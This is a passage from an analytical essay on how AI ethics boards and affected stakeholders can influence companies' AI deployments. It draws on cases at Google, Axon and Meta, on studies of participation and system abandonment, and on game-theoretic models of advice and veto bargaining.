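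*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, points instead to strong resistance to some of the people Google had picked as members. That is probably the better explanation, because a council that was to meet four times a year had barely had time in eight days to give any advice for executives to ignore. The vague mandate may explain why Google could close the council so easily, since closing it would delay no projects if none needed its opinion.

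Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board for three years. In 2022, without consulting the board, the company announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. By Schuett and colleagues' count, nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. Late that year Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, to give feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

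The Axon case is more troubling than Google's because Axon's board had existed long enough to become part of how the company worked, yet its members still couldn't make Axon consult them about the most contentious product it had proposed. The board's replacement may have the same weakness. If Axon chooses the "limited number of products" for review, it can leave out products as contentious as the drone.

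### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer and has some power. It reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Oversight Board (2026), it has 20 members from around the world, its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations. Most of its work concerns speech rather than whether to deploy an AI system, but Schuett and colleagues count it as an AI ethics board, and its members now recommend its structure to AI companies.

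Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* describes two rulings from September 2026 that show how the powers differ. One concerned an AI-generated video that made a Scottish politician appear to say inflammatory things about refugees. Meta had left it up, partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it. The Board said Meta should have removed it for hateful conduct. The other video ridiculed a volunteer who promotes menstrual health education. Meta automatically closed a report about it and then an appeal, and removed the video only after the Board got involved.

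Like an override, a binding ruling settles one case but leaves in place the process that closed the volunteer's appeal. The Board can only recommend changes to that process. For example, it recommended that Meta prioritize likely AI content when users report it. Meta has 60 days to reply and may refuse.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) gives the most quoted figures on the Board's influence: more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, with roughly 75% of the recommendations adopted by Meta "either whole or in part". Yoshino and Lemos are both Board members, and they state that the 75% is the Board's own count. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* dates its first decisions to January 2021, so by July 2026 it had issued about three decisions a month.

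Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. This supports the Board's figure for how many recommendations it has made, but it doesn't show how many Meta adopted, because a response can be a refusal. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* also gives 75% as the share Meta has "ultimately implemented", but omits that some of the adoptions were partial. None of these figures is an independent count of what Meta changed.

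The qualification could matter a lot. If the 75% applied to all 326 recommendations, Meta would have adopted about 245. If half of those were partial adoptions, Meta would have adopted fewer than four in ten recommendations in full. The percentage also counts a request for a clearer definition the same as a request to rebuild a labelling system, and it includes anything Meta would have done anyway. An outside researcher could get a better measure by sampling the adopted recommendations, checking whether Meta's products changed as the Board had asked, and looking for evidence that Meta had already planned the changes.

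Meta's record on some important subjects is worse than average. Engadget reports that the company hasn't agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI content. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Board asked Meta to set measurable benchmarks for its election integrity programmes and publish the results. Four years later, the Board said Meta had still not published figures that adequately measure how well its enforcement works, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*.

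The Board had even less influence over the largest policy change since its creation. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes and roll back moderation standards that protected immigrants and LGBT people. He had reportedly consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta. A co-chair of the Board later said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Although Meta had to respond to the Board's advice, it apparently had no duty to seek that advice before changing its rules.

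So the Board succeeds where its decisions are binding. More than 200 times, people outside Meta have made the final decision on what Meta must do with a post. On policy, the Board's influence depends on whether Meta agrees, and the 75% figure doesn't measure how often the Board changed Meta's mind.

### How companies can discount advice

Axon and Meta both announced their decisions before asking their boards. This matters because advice gets harder to follow as a project advances. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on a product proposal, then $2 million on building the product, and then signs contracts with 30 customers. Heeding a board's objection to the proposal would mean writing off $50,000, while heeding the same objection after the contracts are signed would mean writing off over $2 million and disappointing 30 customers. Even a public announcement makes advice harder to follow, because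 the chief executive would have to retract it publicly.

An advisory board also can't object to a problem the company hasn't told it about, or warn the public about one it isn't allowed to disclose. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors show how detailed such restrictions can get, though they cover testers and not an advisory board. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months and publish two reports.

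OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

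The company usually chooses a board's members and decides whether to pay them. Google chose the members of its council, and critics objected to its choices. It offered them no pay, which gave them less reason to please Google but also less reason to spend much time on the work. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which makes the Board dependent on Meta. Meta considered withdrawing the money and abandoning the Board, then allocated $13 million to keep it running through at least 2028. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the same conflict of interest when AI developers pick their own safety auditors.

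The Board depends on Meta's money but still criticised the company publicly in September and October 2026. We can't tell whether it softened or dropped other criticisms. Members who know the funding comes up for renewal have a reason to be careful, even if nobody at Meta mentions it.

No particular executive at Google would have had to read its council's advice. Meta's duty to reply is an improvement because it puts the company's reasons on record, where journalists and users can compare them with what it later does. But Meta can still reject the advice. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes a similar point about outside testing. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior without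 a complementary suite of tools".

Advisers can resign when a company ignores them, as nine members of Axon's advisory board did. After Meta changed its policies in January 2025, a coalition of more than 250 civil society groups urged all members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign, arguing that staying helped conceal that the Board had "no real power". The Board's co-chairs replied that it would examine the new policies and continue to issue binding decisions.

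The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta, so the coalition was wrong that it had no real power. A mass resignation in February 2025 would have embarrassed Meta, but it would have ended those rulings unless Meta found replacements. The volunteer in the 2026 video might then have had nobody to turn to after Meta closed her case. Axon's members had less to give up, because a company that doesn't consult its advisers has already taken away most of their influence. In either case, a board can resign only once, and members who leave lose their access to the company and have less influence over its next product.

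### Consulting customers instead of claimants

A company can also skip the board and ask the people its system affects. Official guidance is enthusiastic about this. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies and campaign groups. They found five expected benefits:

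- shifting some power over decisions towards affected communities;
- a better understanding of the setting in which people will use the system;
- earlier warning of risks;
- greater understanding and trust;
- public scrutiny.

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance were the main reasons for involving stakeholders. The researchers conclude that established practice largely fails to achieve the aims of guidance on stakeholder involvement.

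This is partly because of how companies make software. In agile development, the most common approach, developers work closely with customers and revise the product in short cycles. In user-centred design, they test it repeatedly with the people who will operate it. Both approaches involve stakeholders but can leave out the people the system affects most. In the benefits office, the customer is the department that buys the fraud software, and the users are the four reviewers. The supplier could meet both groups regularly without ever speaking to a claimant.

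Exact percentages from the survey wouldn't mean much, because Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, where they couldn't search for AI practitioners directly and had to rely on screening questions. But they asked most questions about one specific system that the participant had worked on, which makes it harder to describe good intentions instead of real practice. People also tend to present their own work favourably, so if anything, participants might have exaggerated their ethical motives.

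Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain this lack of influence, because academic projects often limit stakeholders too. Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier review of 80 research articles on academic projects that developed software with outside stakeholders. Most of the projects gave the stakeholders no power over the core objectives. For example, a claimant who helps an office choose between two versions of a refusal letter may improve the letter, but the office hasn't asked her whether software should refuse claims.

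In another earlier study, Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners who already favoured public participation. The practitioners knew the recommended methods but rarely saw their own employers use them, and they often blamed the time and money required. Participation is probably even rarer in organisations without such supporters, since even these employees couldn't get a budget for it.

### What makes organisations withdraw a system

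Organisations sometimes abandon AI systems after people object. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines the reasons for abandonment, using 91 cases found among the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or about privacy and security, contributed to 81 of these decisions. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half (48 in the paper's text, 45 in its table), and legal concerns to about 40%. The categories overlap because many cases had several causes.

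"Stakeholder feedback" here was frequently a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or an investigation by journalists, and it seldom resembled a consultation. It also tended to come late. Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them, and stopped only about 5% at the proposal stage.

The data can't establish that public anger succeeds where polite advice fails, though they might suggest it. The database collects incidents that attracted public attention, so it would miss a system that a company quietly dropped because its ethics board objected in private. It also doesn't give the success rate of public anger. If 48 organisations in the database abandoned their systems after a serious backlash, the success rate would be 80% if 60 had faced one, but only about 5% if 1,000 had. Chappidi and Singh studied why organisations abandoned systems.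 To estimate the effect of protest, they would also have needed to know how many organisations kept their systems despite it.

They also surveyed practitioners to learn about less public decisions. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five that participants thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. Across these 17 cases, participants cited technical and other development problems in 14, lack of resources and organisational dynamics in nine each, stakeholder feedback in eight, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one. The sample is tiny and mixes abandoned systems with ones that organisations kept. Still, the contrast with the public database is large enough to suggest that ethical objections are less prominent in ordinary project decisions than in public controversies.

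One participant had warned a client that a system might produce false information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most participants said their organisation had no specific process for deciding whether to abandon a project. Without one, an adviser with a good argument for stopping a project may have no meeting at which to raise it.

Objections about cost sometimes have more influence than ethical ones, or at least companies and universities find them easier to acknowledge. Critics of Stanford's language model Alpaca worried about misinformation, but the university's public statement on withdrawing it mentioned only maintenance costs. Chappidi and Singh suggest using cost arguments against systems that also carry ethical risks. In the benefits office, a claimants' group might be more persuasive if it estimated what 500 successful appeals would cost than if it called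 the software unfair, even if its members care more about the unfairness. This tactic would fail against an unfair system that is cheap to run.

Even when a protest succeeds, its effects may not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the organisation hadn't really given up the system. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped its "Safe City" video surveillance programme and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis but kept the rest of the product. Removing it may have been a sensible response to the complaint, but it achieved very little for anyone who objected to automated screening itself.

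### Designing a board that is harder to ignore

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and its resources. The companies discussed above went wrong on different choices. Google's trouble began with its board's members, and the company had hardly specified the board's responsibilities. Axon's board had no effective right to see the drone project in time, and Meta's board lacks binding power over policy.

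Overseeing releases is the responsibility they consider that comes closest to giving a board a say over deployment. A board could write the company's general release policy or examine the risks of each model before launch. Depending on its powers, it might then delay or veto the launch. But a right to review every release wouldn't have given Axon's advisory board a say before the company announced its drones, because they were still only a plan. The board would have needed a right to see new projects at the start.

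A board without binding powers can advise the company's directors, who have the authority to act. Schuett and colleagues caution that an ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything, so advising them works best when they take the risks seriously and have a good relationship with the board. Board members need the directors' goodwill most when they have something unwelcome to say, but each unwelcome report reduces that goodwill.

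Some little-known boards may have more influence. Schuett and colleagues say that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the company's human rights policy, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A committee involved before a release could plausibly have more influence than a famous outside board that hears about it afterwards. But outsiders can't easily judge how much such a committee changed, and the company has an incentive to describe it as important.

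Giving an ethics board more responsibility can also backfire, because engineers who know the board will assess a model's risks might assess them less carefully themselves. This would be especially dangerous if the board is part-time and only has the resources for a quick check. Green made a similar complaint about human oversight. Schuett and colleagues think clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce the problem.

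Candelon and colleagues argue that a review board should be able to veto AI projects, publish its recommendations and report whether the company followed them. An executive, ideally the chief risk officer, would chair the board and sign off on every project. This would address the confusion at Google about who was supposed to act, but it would also give the veto to someone whose career depends on the chief executive.

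In the same article, Candelon and colleagues tell chief executives to make sure their boards don't impede innovation or deployment. A veto that never impedes deployment is useless, so the board and the chief executive are bound to clash at some point. Candelon and colleagues say a stronger, more credible board is less likely to be a bottleneck, but they offer no evidence for this. In their main example, a drugstore chain found that its AI would consistently recommend closing stores in poor and minority neighbourhoods, and its managers stepped in because they disliked the result. Any reasonable ethics board would have agreed with the managers, so the example doesn't test the claim.

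Yoshino and Lemos propose conditions that would make a board harder for a company to control. These include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms for members whom the company could remove only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. The company would also have to respond publicly to both rulings and advice. Meta's Board seems to lack irrevocable funding, given that Meta recently considered cutting it off. The proposed conditions also don't clearly require a company to consult the board before changing a policy, a protection the Board lacked in January 2025.

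Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, also drew on her experience as a member of Meta's Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Earlier that year, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she criticised the long document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave, calling it a constitution "about vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos endorse her objection that it has no enforcement mechanism. That objection is fair for any set of principles that only its author can interpret and enforce.

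These writers all have a stake in the model they recommend. The Oversight Board wants to work with companies besides Meta, and on 1 October 2026 it published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company had publicly shown interest by July. The Board had just tested ten AI models with politically sensitive requests and published suggestions for their developers, but it had no formal way to influence those developers.

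Whether a company keeps its promise to obey a board when the two disagree may depend on the board's legal structure. An internal committee gets its powers from the company's management, which can usually take them back. Schuett and colleagues describe an alternative in which the board is a separate legal entity and a contract governs its relationship with the company. If the company promised in that contract not to launch a product over the board's objection, launching it anyway would be a breach, and the board could go to court. The board's power would then depend largely on whether the company could end the contract before the launch.

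## What does an enforceable veto change that advice does not?

A board that can go to court over a broken contract can stop a launch that an advisory board could only criticise. Several arrangements fall between the two. For example, the law might require the director of the benefits office to wait while claimants comment on the fraud software, or to reach an agreement with them.

### Advice, delay, agreement and refusal

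Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, ranked arrangements for citizen participation by how much power they give people over the result. The ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) has eight rungs, and many of its examples come from Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein calls the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. Even on the highest of these, residents may advise but officials keep "the continued right to decide".

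Residents gain real power on rung 6, partnership, where they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. On rung 7, delegated power, they hold most of the seats on the deciding body, or a veto they can use if negotiation fails. On rung 8, citizen control, they run the programme.

| Arrangement | What happens if the group still objects | Arnstein's rung |
|---|---|---|
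| Advice | The deployer may go ahead at once | 4 or 5 |
| Suspensive consultation | The deployer may go ahead once the consultation ends | 4 or 5, plus a delay |
| Co-decision | Neither side can act alone, and an agreed procedure settles the deadlock | 6 |
| Veto | The deployer may not go ahead | 7 |

Suspensive consultation, a duty to consult that bars deployment until the consultation ends, has no rung of its own. Strictly, it is tokenism, because the deployer still decides. But delay can give people leverage. Philadelphia's officials wrote a Model Cities funding application of more than 400 pages, then called community leaders to a hasty meeting to endorse it. A spokesman threatened a protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. Residents used the time to replace a weak advisory role with a strong agreement to share power, and the city submitted their text word for word.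 The delay worked because the residents could also threaten a protest. A deployer who expects no trouble can wait for the consultation to end and then deploy.

Co-decision includes co-determination, the legal rule that an employer needs the agreement of workers' representatives for certain decisions. Works councils in some countries can refuse this agreement.

Most public involvement in AI is lower on the ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users on the informing or consultation rungs "at best". *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they come without enforceable rights. By the same standard, Meta's duty to respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations is on rung 5, because Meta can reject them.

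### The parts of an enforceable veto

Suppose a city gives claimants a veto over the benefits office's fraud software. The veto will bind an unwilling director only if the rules provide:

- a named holder, such as an elected claimants' panel, because "the community" can't sign a refusal;
- defined triggers, such as the first use of the software and any extension to new kinds of claim;
- access to information, including error rates and test results, in time for the panel to study them;
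- no deployment without consent, so that the software stays off if the panel doesn't answer;
- standing to sue, meaning the legal right to bring a case if the director goes ahead anyway;
- a remedy such as an injunction, a court order that stops the deployment (if a court could only award damages, the office could pay them and carry on);
- protection from retaliation, so that the director can't cut the panel's funding or a member's benefits after a refusal;
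- a stated rule for who may overrule the panel, and on what grounds.

A director who wants to get around the veto will probably start with the rules on which changes need consent. If software updates don't need consent, the office can get approval for a cautious version and replace it a month later.

Philadelphia's residents had some of these parts. Their organisation, the Area Wide Council, held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and could send representatives to every planning meeting. The city's Model Cities agency could not submit a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents. The residents also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own planners and organisers. However, the agency whose plans they could hold up provided that money, so it might have punished them by ending the contract.

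Federal law gave the city council a final veto over the plan, so the council could reject it even if residents had accepted it. Imposing a plan that residents had refused is a different power, and a rule about overruling should specify which of the two it allows. In Richmond, California, the city council agreed to a citizens' "counter-veto", but Arnstein found its terms ambiguous, and nobody had yet tested them.

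### Why advice weakens as interests diverge

Good advisers are useful because they know things the decision-maker doesn't. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much of that knowledge gets through when the adviser and the decision-maker want different things. In the model, the adviser knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the decision-maker then does whatever suits the decision-maker best. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a set of MIT course notes, includes a version simple enough to work out by hand.

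Suppose the fraud software's risk is between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the claimants' adviser knows the number. The director wants restrictions that match the risk, so a risk of 40 calls for restrictions of 40. The adviser wants them ten points tighter. If the director believed every report, the adviser would report 50 when the risk was 40. The director would expect this and subtract ten, so the adviser would add 20, and so on. The director therefore can't rely on any exact number.

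A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether the risk is below or above 30. The director sets restrictions at 15 after hearing "below" and at 65 after hearing "above", the midpoint of each range. If the risk is exactly 30, the adviser wants restrictions of 40, which is 25 points from either response. The adviser prefers 15 at any lower risk and 65 at any higher risk, and so has no reason to lie.

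If the adviser wanted restrictions only five points tighter, three messages could be credible, with the divisions at about 13 and 47. If the adviser wanted them 25 or more points tighter, the director could learn nothing from any message. The director would also learn nothing from an adviser who wants the software banned whatever its risk, because that adviser would make the same plea in every case.

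The example also shows that advice doesn't make restrictions tighter on average, even when the director listens. With two messages, the director sets restrictions at 15 in 30% of cases and at 65 in 70%, which averages 50. Without an adviser, the director would have chosen 50 every time. The advice benefits both sides by making the restrictions fit the risk better, but it gives the adviser no power. A veto does, because the director has to respect a refusal even after learning nothing from it.

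In the model, nobody can check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such "cheap talk" models with ones in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Real advisers often have some evidence. If reviewers find 80 wrong decisions in a sample of 800, they can show the director the files. That can settle an argument about the error rate, but a director who accepts the figure may still think the savings are worth the errors.

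Advisers can also give bad advice because they want to please the decision-maker. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts tended to recommend what the decision-maker already favoured, even when everyone knew the experts were unbiased, so decision-makers discounted their recommendations. The researchers concluded that disclosing experts' incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. A company that publishes how it pays its board members may therefore still get biased advice from them.

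### A veto that nobody casts

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies people who can refuse a proposal but can't make one. One of its main examples is a local school budget. An official who wants to spend as much as possible puts a single figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which may be zero. Voters who want a modest budget can't vote for one, so they may approve an extravagant budget to keep the schools open.

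The same reasoning applies to AI. On a scale from 0 (no deployment) to 10 (full deployment), the company prefers 10 and the affected group prefers 3. In the benefits office, 3 might mean the software handles only simple renewals, and 10 might mean it decides every claim. Without a veto, the company chooses 10.

With a veto, the group compares the company's proposal with no deployment, or 0. The group wants 3, so 0 and 6 are equally far from its preferred level. If it dislikes too much deployment exactly as much as too little, it will accept anything up to 6. The company knows this, so it proposes 6, and the group accepts without using its veto. More generally, a group in this position accepts anything up to twice its preferred level, a rule that also appears in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024).

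The veto cut deployment from 10 to 6 without being used, so counting vetoes would miss its effect. But a group that was too frightened or badly informed to refuse would also issue no vetoes. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the company would have deployed without the veto, perhaps from its early plans or from what it did in places where nobody could refuse.

The group is much better off than under full deployment, which was seven points from its preference, but no better off than with no deployment, since 0 and 6 are equally far from 3. A veto protects the group from any outcome worse than the starting point but doesn't let it propose a better one. If the group made the single proposal instead, it would propose 3, and the company would accept because it prefers 3 to 0.

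A partner on rung 6 who can draft proposals may do better than a group on rung 7 that can only refuse them, which complicates Arnstein's ranking. Philadelphia's residents could draft their own plans as well as delay the city's.

### When the system is already running

The result also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the software is already running at 10 and the veto covers only changes, a refusal leaves it at 10. The company has no reason to propose anything lower, so the veto achieves nothing. Other starting points give other results:

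| Level already running | Highest level the group accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The group does better if the software is already running at 2 than if it isn't running at all. At 2 the group is nearly satisfied, so the company can't get much by threatening to leave the software as it is. Romer and Rosenthal likewise found that most voters may be better off if an official can levy some tax without their approval than if every tax needs a vote.

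Exempting pilots from the veto would help the group only if the exemption came with a low limit on their size. A company that could choose the size of its own pilot would start above 6, call it a trial and refuse to shrink it.

Lawmakers could deal with existing systems by making permission expire. A company with a system running at 10 would then need fresh consent. If the group refused, the level would fall to 0, so the company could get at most 6. But expiry can leave the group worse off if it already likes the system. When a system is running at 4, the group can block any increase. Once permission expires, the alternative becomes 0, and the company can again ask for 6. Romer and Rosenthal gave a similar warning about "sunset" laws, which end government programmes unless legislators renew them. They argued that when most legislators want to keep a programme, the threat of losing it could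 strengthen the agency that writes the budget.

Weak enforcement also changes the result. If the software isn't running yet and a court would uphold the group's refusal only half the time, refusing gives equal chances of 0 and 10. Those outcomes are three and seven points from what the group wants, an average of five, so the group would accept anything up to 8. The company therefore has to come down to 8, compared with 6 under a veto that always holds. The group's right to sue and the court's power to issue an injunction affect the deal even if the group never uses its veto and nobody goes to court.

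### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that deployment varies along a single scale, that the group acts as one, and that the company makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. It also assumes that the company knows the group's limit and can't pay the group to accept more.

The limit of 6 depends on the group disliking too much and too little deployment equally. If each point above 3 hurt claimants twice as much as each point below it, they would accept only up to 4.5. If the group decides by majority vote, the company needs only a majority of its members to approve. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. The voter whose approval sets the limit changes as the old bridge gets better, so that voter isn't always the one with the middle preference.

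The bridge example raises a more serious problem for public services, because voters will pay more for a new bridge when the old one is worse. In the benefits office, the alternative to software is staff who decide claims by hand. If the director lets that service decline until claimants wait four months for an answer, claimants might find going without software as bad as having it at level 8. The company could then get level 8 even though the claimants' veto hasn't changed. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official can't control the fall-back. That is reasonable when a statute sets it, but much less so when the official also runs the service.

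The 1978 paper also proposed a test of its model. Oregon let school districts spend a certain amount each year without a vote, based on what each district had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a low allowance should end up with higher budgets, other things equal, because their voters face a worse alternative if they reject the proposed budget. The paper doesn't report a result.

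### When the company doesn't know the group's limit

Suppose the company thinks there's a 60% chance that the group will accept up to 8 and a 40% chance that it will accept only up to 4. The group would accept 4 in either case, but proposing 8 gives the company 4.8 on average, so it proposes 8 and the group vetoes the proposal 40% of the time. Some of those vetoes leave both sides worse off, since both would have preferred a deployment at 2 to none. If the chances were reversed, proposing 8 would give only 3.2 on average, so the company would propose 4. A group whose limit was 8 would then get exactly the level it wanted.

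So a group can gain by keeping its limit to itself. If it announces that it could live with 6, it will get 6.

The company might also offer the group a choice. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) found conditions in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* under which a proposer does best by letting the veto holder pick any level between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. One such condition is that lower preferred levels are always more likely than higher ones. A group that wanted 3 would then get 3, although it still had no right to propose anything. The company offers less choice when it thinks the group is more likely to share its aims, and in some cases it offers only 10.

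*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) points out that when a proposer can make repeated offers, a veto holder may refuse an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. If both sides are patient, this can remove much of the proposer's advantage, but the proposer can sometimes prevent that by starting with an offer that is deliberately too small.

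Suppose a company wants to deploy a diagnostic tool at 10, and patients want it at either 4 or 6. A proposal of 8 would be safe, since both kinds of patients would accept it over nothing. But the company could open with slightly less than 2. Patients who want 4 accept, because they expect the next offer to be 10, which they would refuse. Patients who want 6 hold out, because 10 is slightly closer to what they want than the opening offer. The company learns their preference from the refusal and gets 10. If the company doesn't mind waiting, this beats a safe 8 when there is more than a 75% chance that the patients want 6. Ali and colleagues found that the same situation can have several stable outcomes, some good for the proposer and others good for the veto holder, so we can't tell from the theory alone who gains from further rounds.

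These examples all assume that the group knows what it wants. Claimants may not know how much software to accept until someone measures its error rate. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models this situation, in which neither side knows the veto holder's preferred level and the proposer controls what they both learn.

Suppose claimants would want the fraud software at 0 if it makes many mistakes and at 6 if it makes few, and they think the two are equally likely. On average they want 3, so they'll accept up to 6. If the company tested the software and published the result, it would get 0 half the time and 10 the other half. That averages 5, so the company does better by not testing.

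The claimants do worse without the test. They accept 6, and half the time they would have rejected the software outright if they had known its error rate. On average, the result is three points from what they would want with that knowledge, compared with two points if the company tests. Access to existing documents wouldn't help them, because the company has no test result to hand over. They would need a right to demand a test before they answer.

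## Who has proposed stakeholder vetoes over AI, and on what terms?

Three recent papers propose giving people affected by AI some power to stop it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes committees that can block military and surveillance uses of university research. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) would grant "veto rights" only over AI systems that pose a high risk to democracy. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) would let paid community bodies set the conditions for high-risk deployments. Only the proposal for university committees has a full procedure for refusing a deployment, and people from affected communities would hold just two of the eight seats.

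| | Sahoo and colleagues | Sahoo and Chhawacharia | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | A committee of eight, two of them from affected communities | Communities can object, but a safety committee decides | Paid community bodies |
| What triggers it | A grant, licence, deployment contract or release that carries a listed risk | A community's petition about a high-risk system | A high-risk deployment |
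| What it blocks | Transfer or use of the research | Nothing directly | Presumably, deployments that miss the threshold |
| Legal basis | Mainly contracts and grant conditions | Regulation and public procurement contracts | Contracts, procurement rules or regulation |
| Who can overrule it | A university appeals board | The safety committee | Not specified |

### Why ethics reviews rarely stop anything

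Sahoo and colleagues believe that universities already know a lot about the risks of AI research but have no way to act on that knowledge. They give three reasons.

One problem is that responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a sale. Suppose a university team develops a face-recognition system, the university licenses it to a company, and the company sells it to a police force that uses it to track an ethnic minority. The researchers can say they never chose the customer, the licensing office that it never dealt with the police, and the company that it never decided whom to track.

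Competition discourages restraint. If a university turns down a military grant, a less scrupulous rival can take the money and do the research anyway, so the university loses funding and achieves little.

The third reason is that an ethics review can replace action, which Sahoo and colleagues call "laundering". The team writes a careful risk assessment, everybody feels they have taken the problem seriously, and the university signs the same licence it would have signed anyway. Green similarly complains that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

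As evidence, the paper reviews the history of face recognition, military funding for autonomous systems, and university partnerships with defence contractors, and identifies points where a university could have refused. These histories show that there were chances to refuse, but not that refusing would have changed much. Face recognition came out of decades of open research at many universities and companies, so if one university had refused, everyone else's algorithms would still have been available. The paper's own argument about competition implies that a veto works only if it covers most competitors.

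### What the toy model can show

Sahoo and colleagues also turn their argument into a small mathematical model. One part covers responsibility when several actors stand between the research and its use. It treats responsibility as equally shared and gives each actor after the first a 95% chance of coordinating with the others. With six actors, enforceability is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that drop comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 0.17.

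The model sets enforceability to 1 for a veto. But a veto also depends on several actors. A committee has to refuse, the licensing office has to put the refusal into a contract, an auditor has to notice if the customer breaks it, and the university has to go to court. If the same formula applied to those four steps, enforceability would be about 0.21, which is higher than 0.13 but far below 1.

The part about competition is more interesting. Each institution chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1. Its payoff has three terms:

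- 0.8 × (1 − *r*) × the average restraint of its competitors, because an institution with few scruples gains most when others turn money down;
- plus 0.3 × *r*, for a reputation as an ethical institution;
- minus 0.6 × *r*², for the cost of restraint.

If competitors show no restraint, an institution does best with a restraint level of 0.25. If competitors are at 0.3, its best level falls to 0.05. The only level at which every institution does best by matching the others is 0.15.

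With a veto, restraint is whatever level the veto imposes, so a modeller who types in 0.9 gets 0.9. The model therefore illustrates the claim that vetoes produce restraint but doesn't test it. The same is true of its estimate of harm, which multiplies enforceability, restraint and the amount of ethics paperwork. With full paperwork but no veto, six actors prevent about 2% of the harm. With a veto set to full restraint, they prevent all of it. (If the paperwork is set to zero, which is the default, even a perfect veto prevents nothing.)

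The payoff formula does support part of the argument. If every institution raised its restraint from 0.15 to about 0.39, each one's payoff would rise from 0.13 to 0.22. No institution could bring this about alone, because any of them would gain by dropping its restraint to zero while the others stayed at 0.39. A binding rule could solve that problem.

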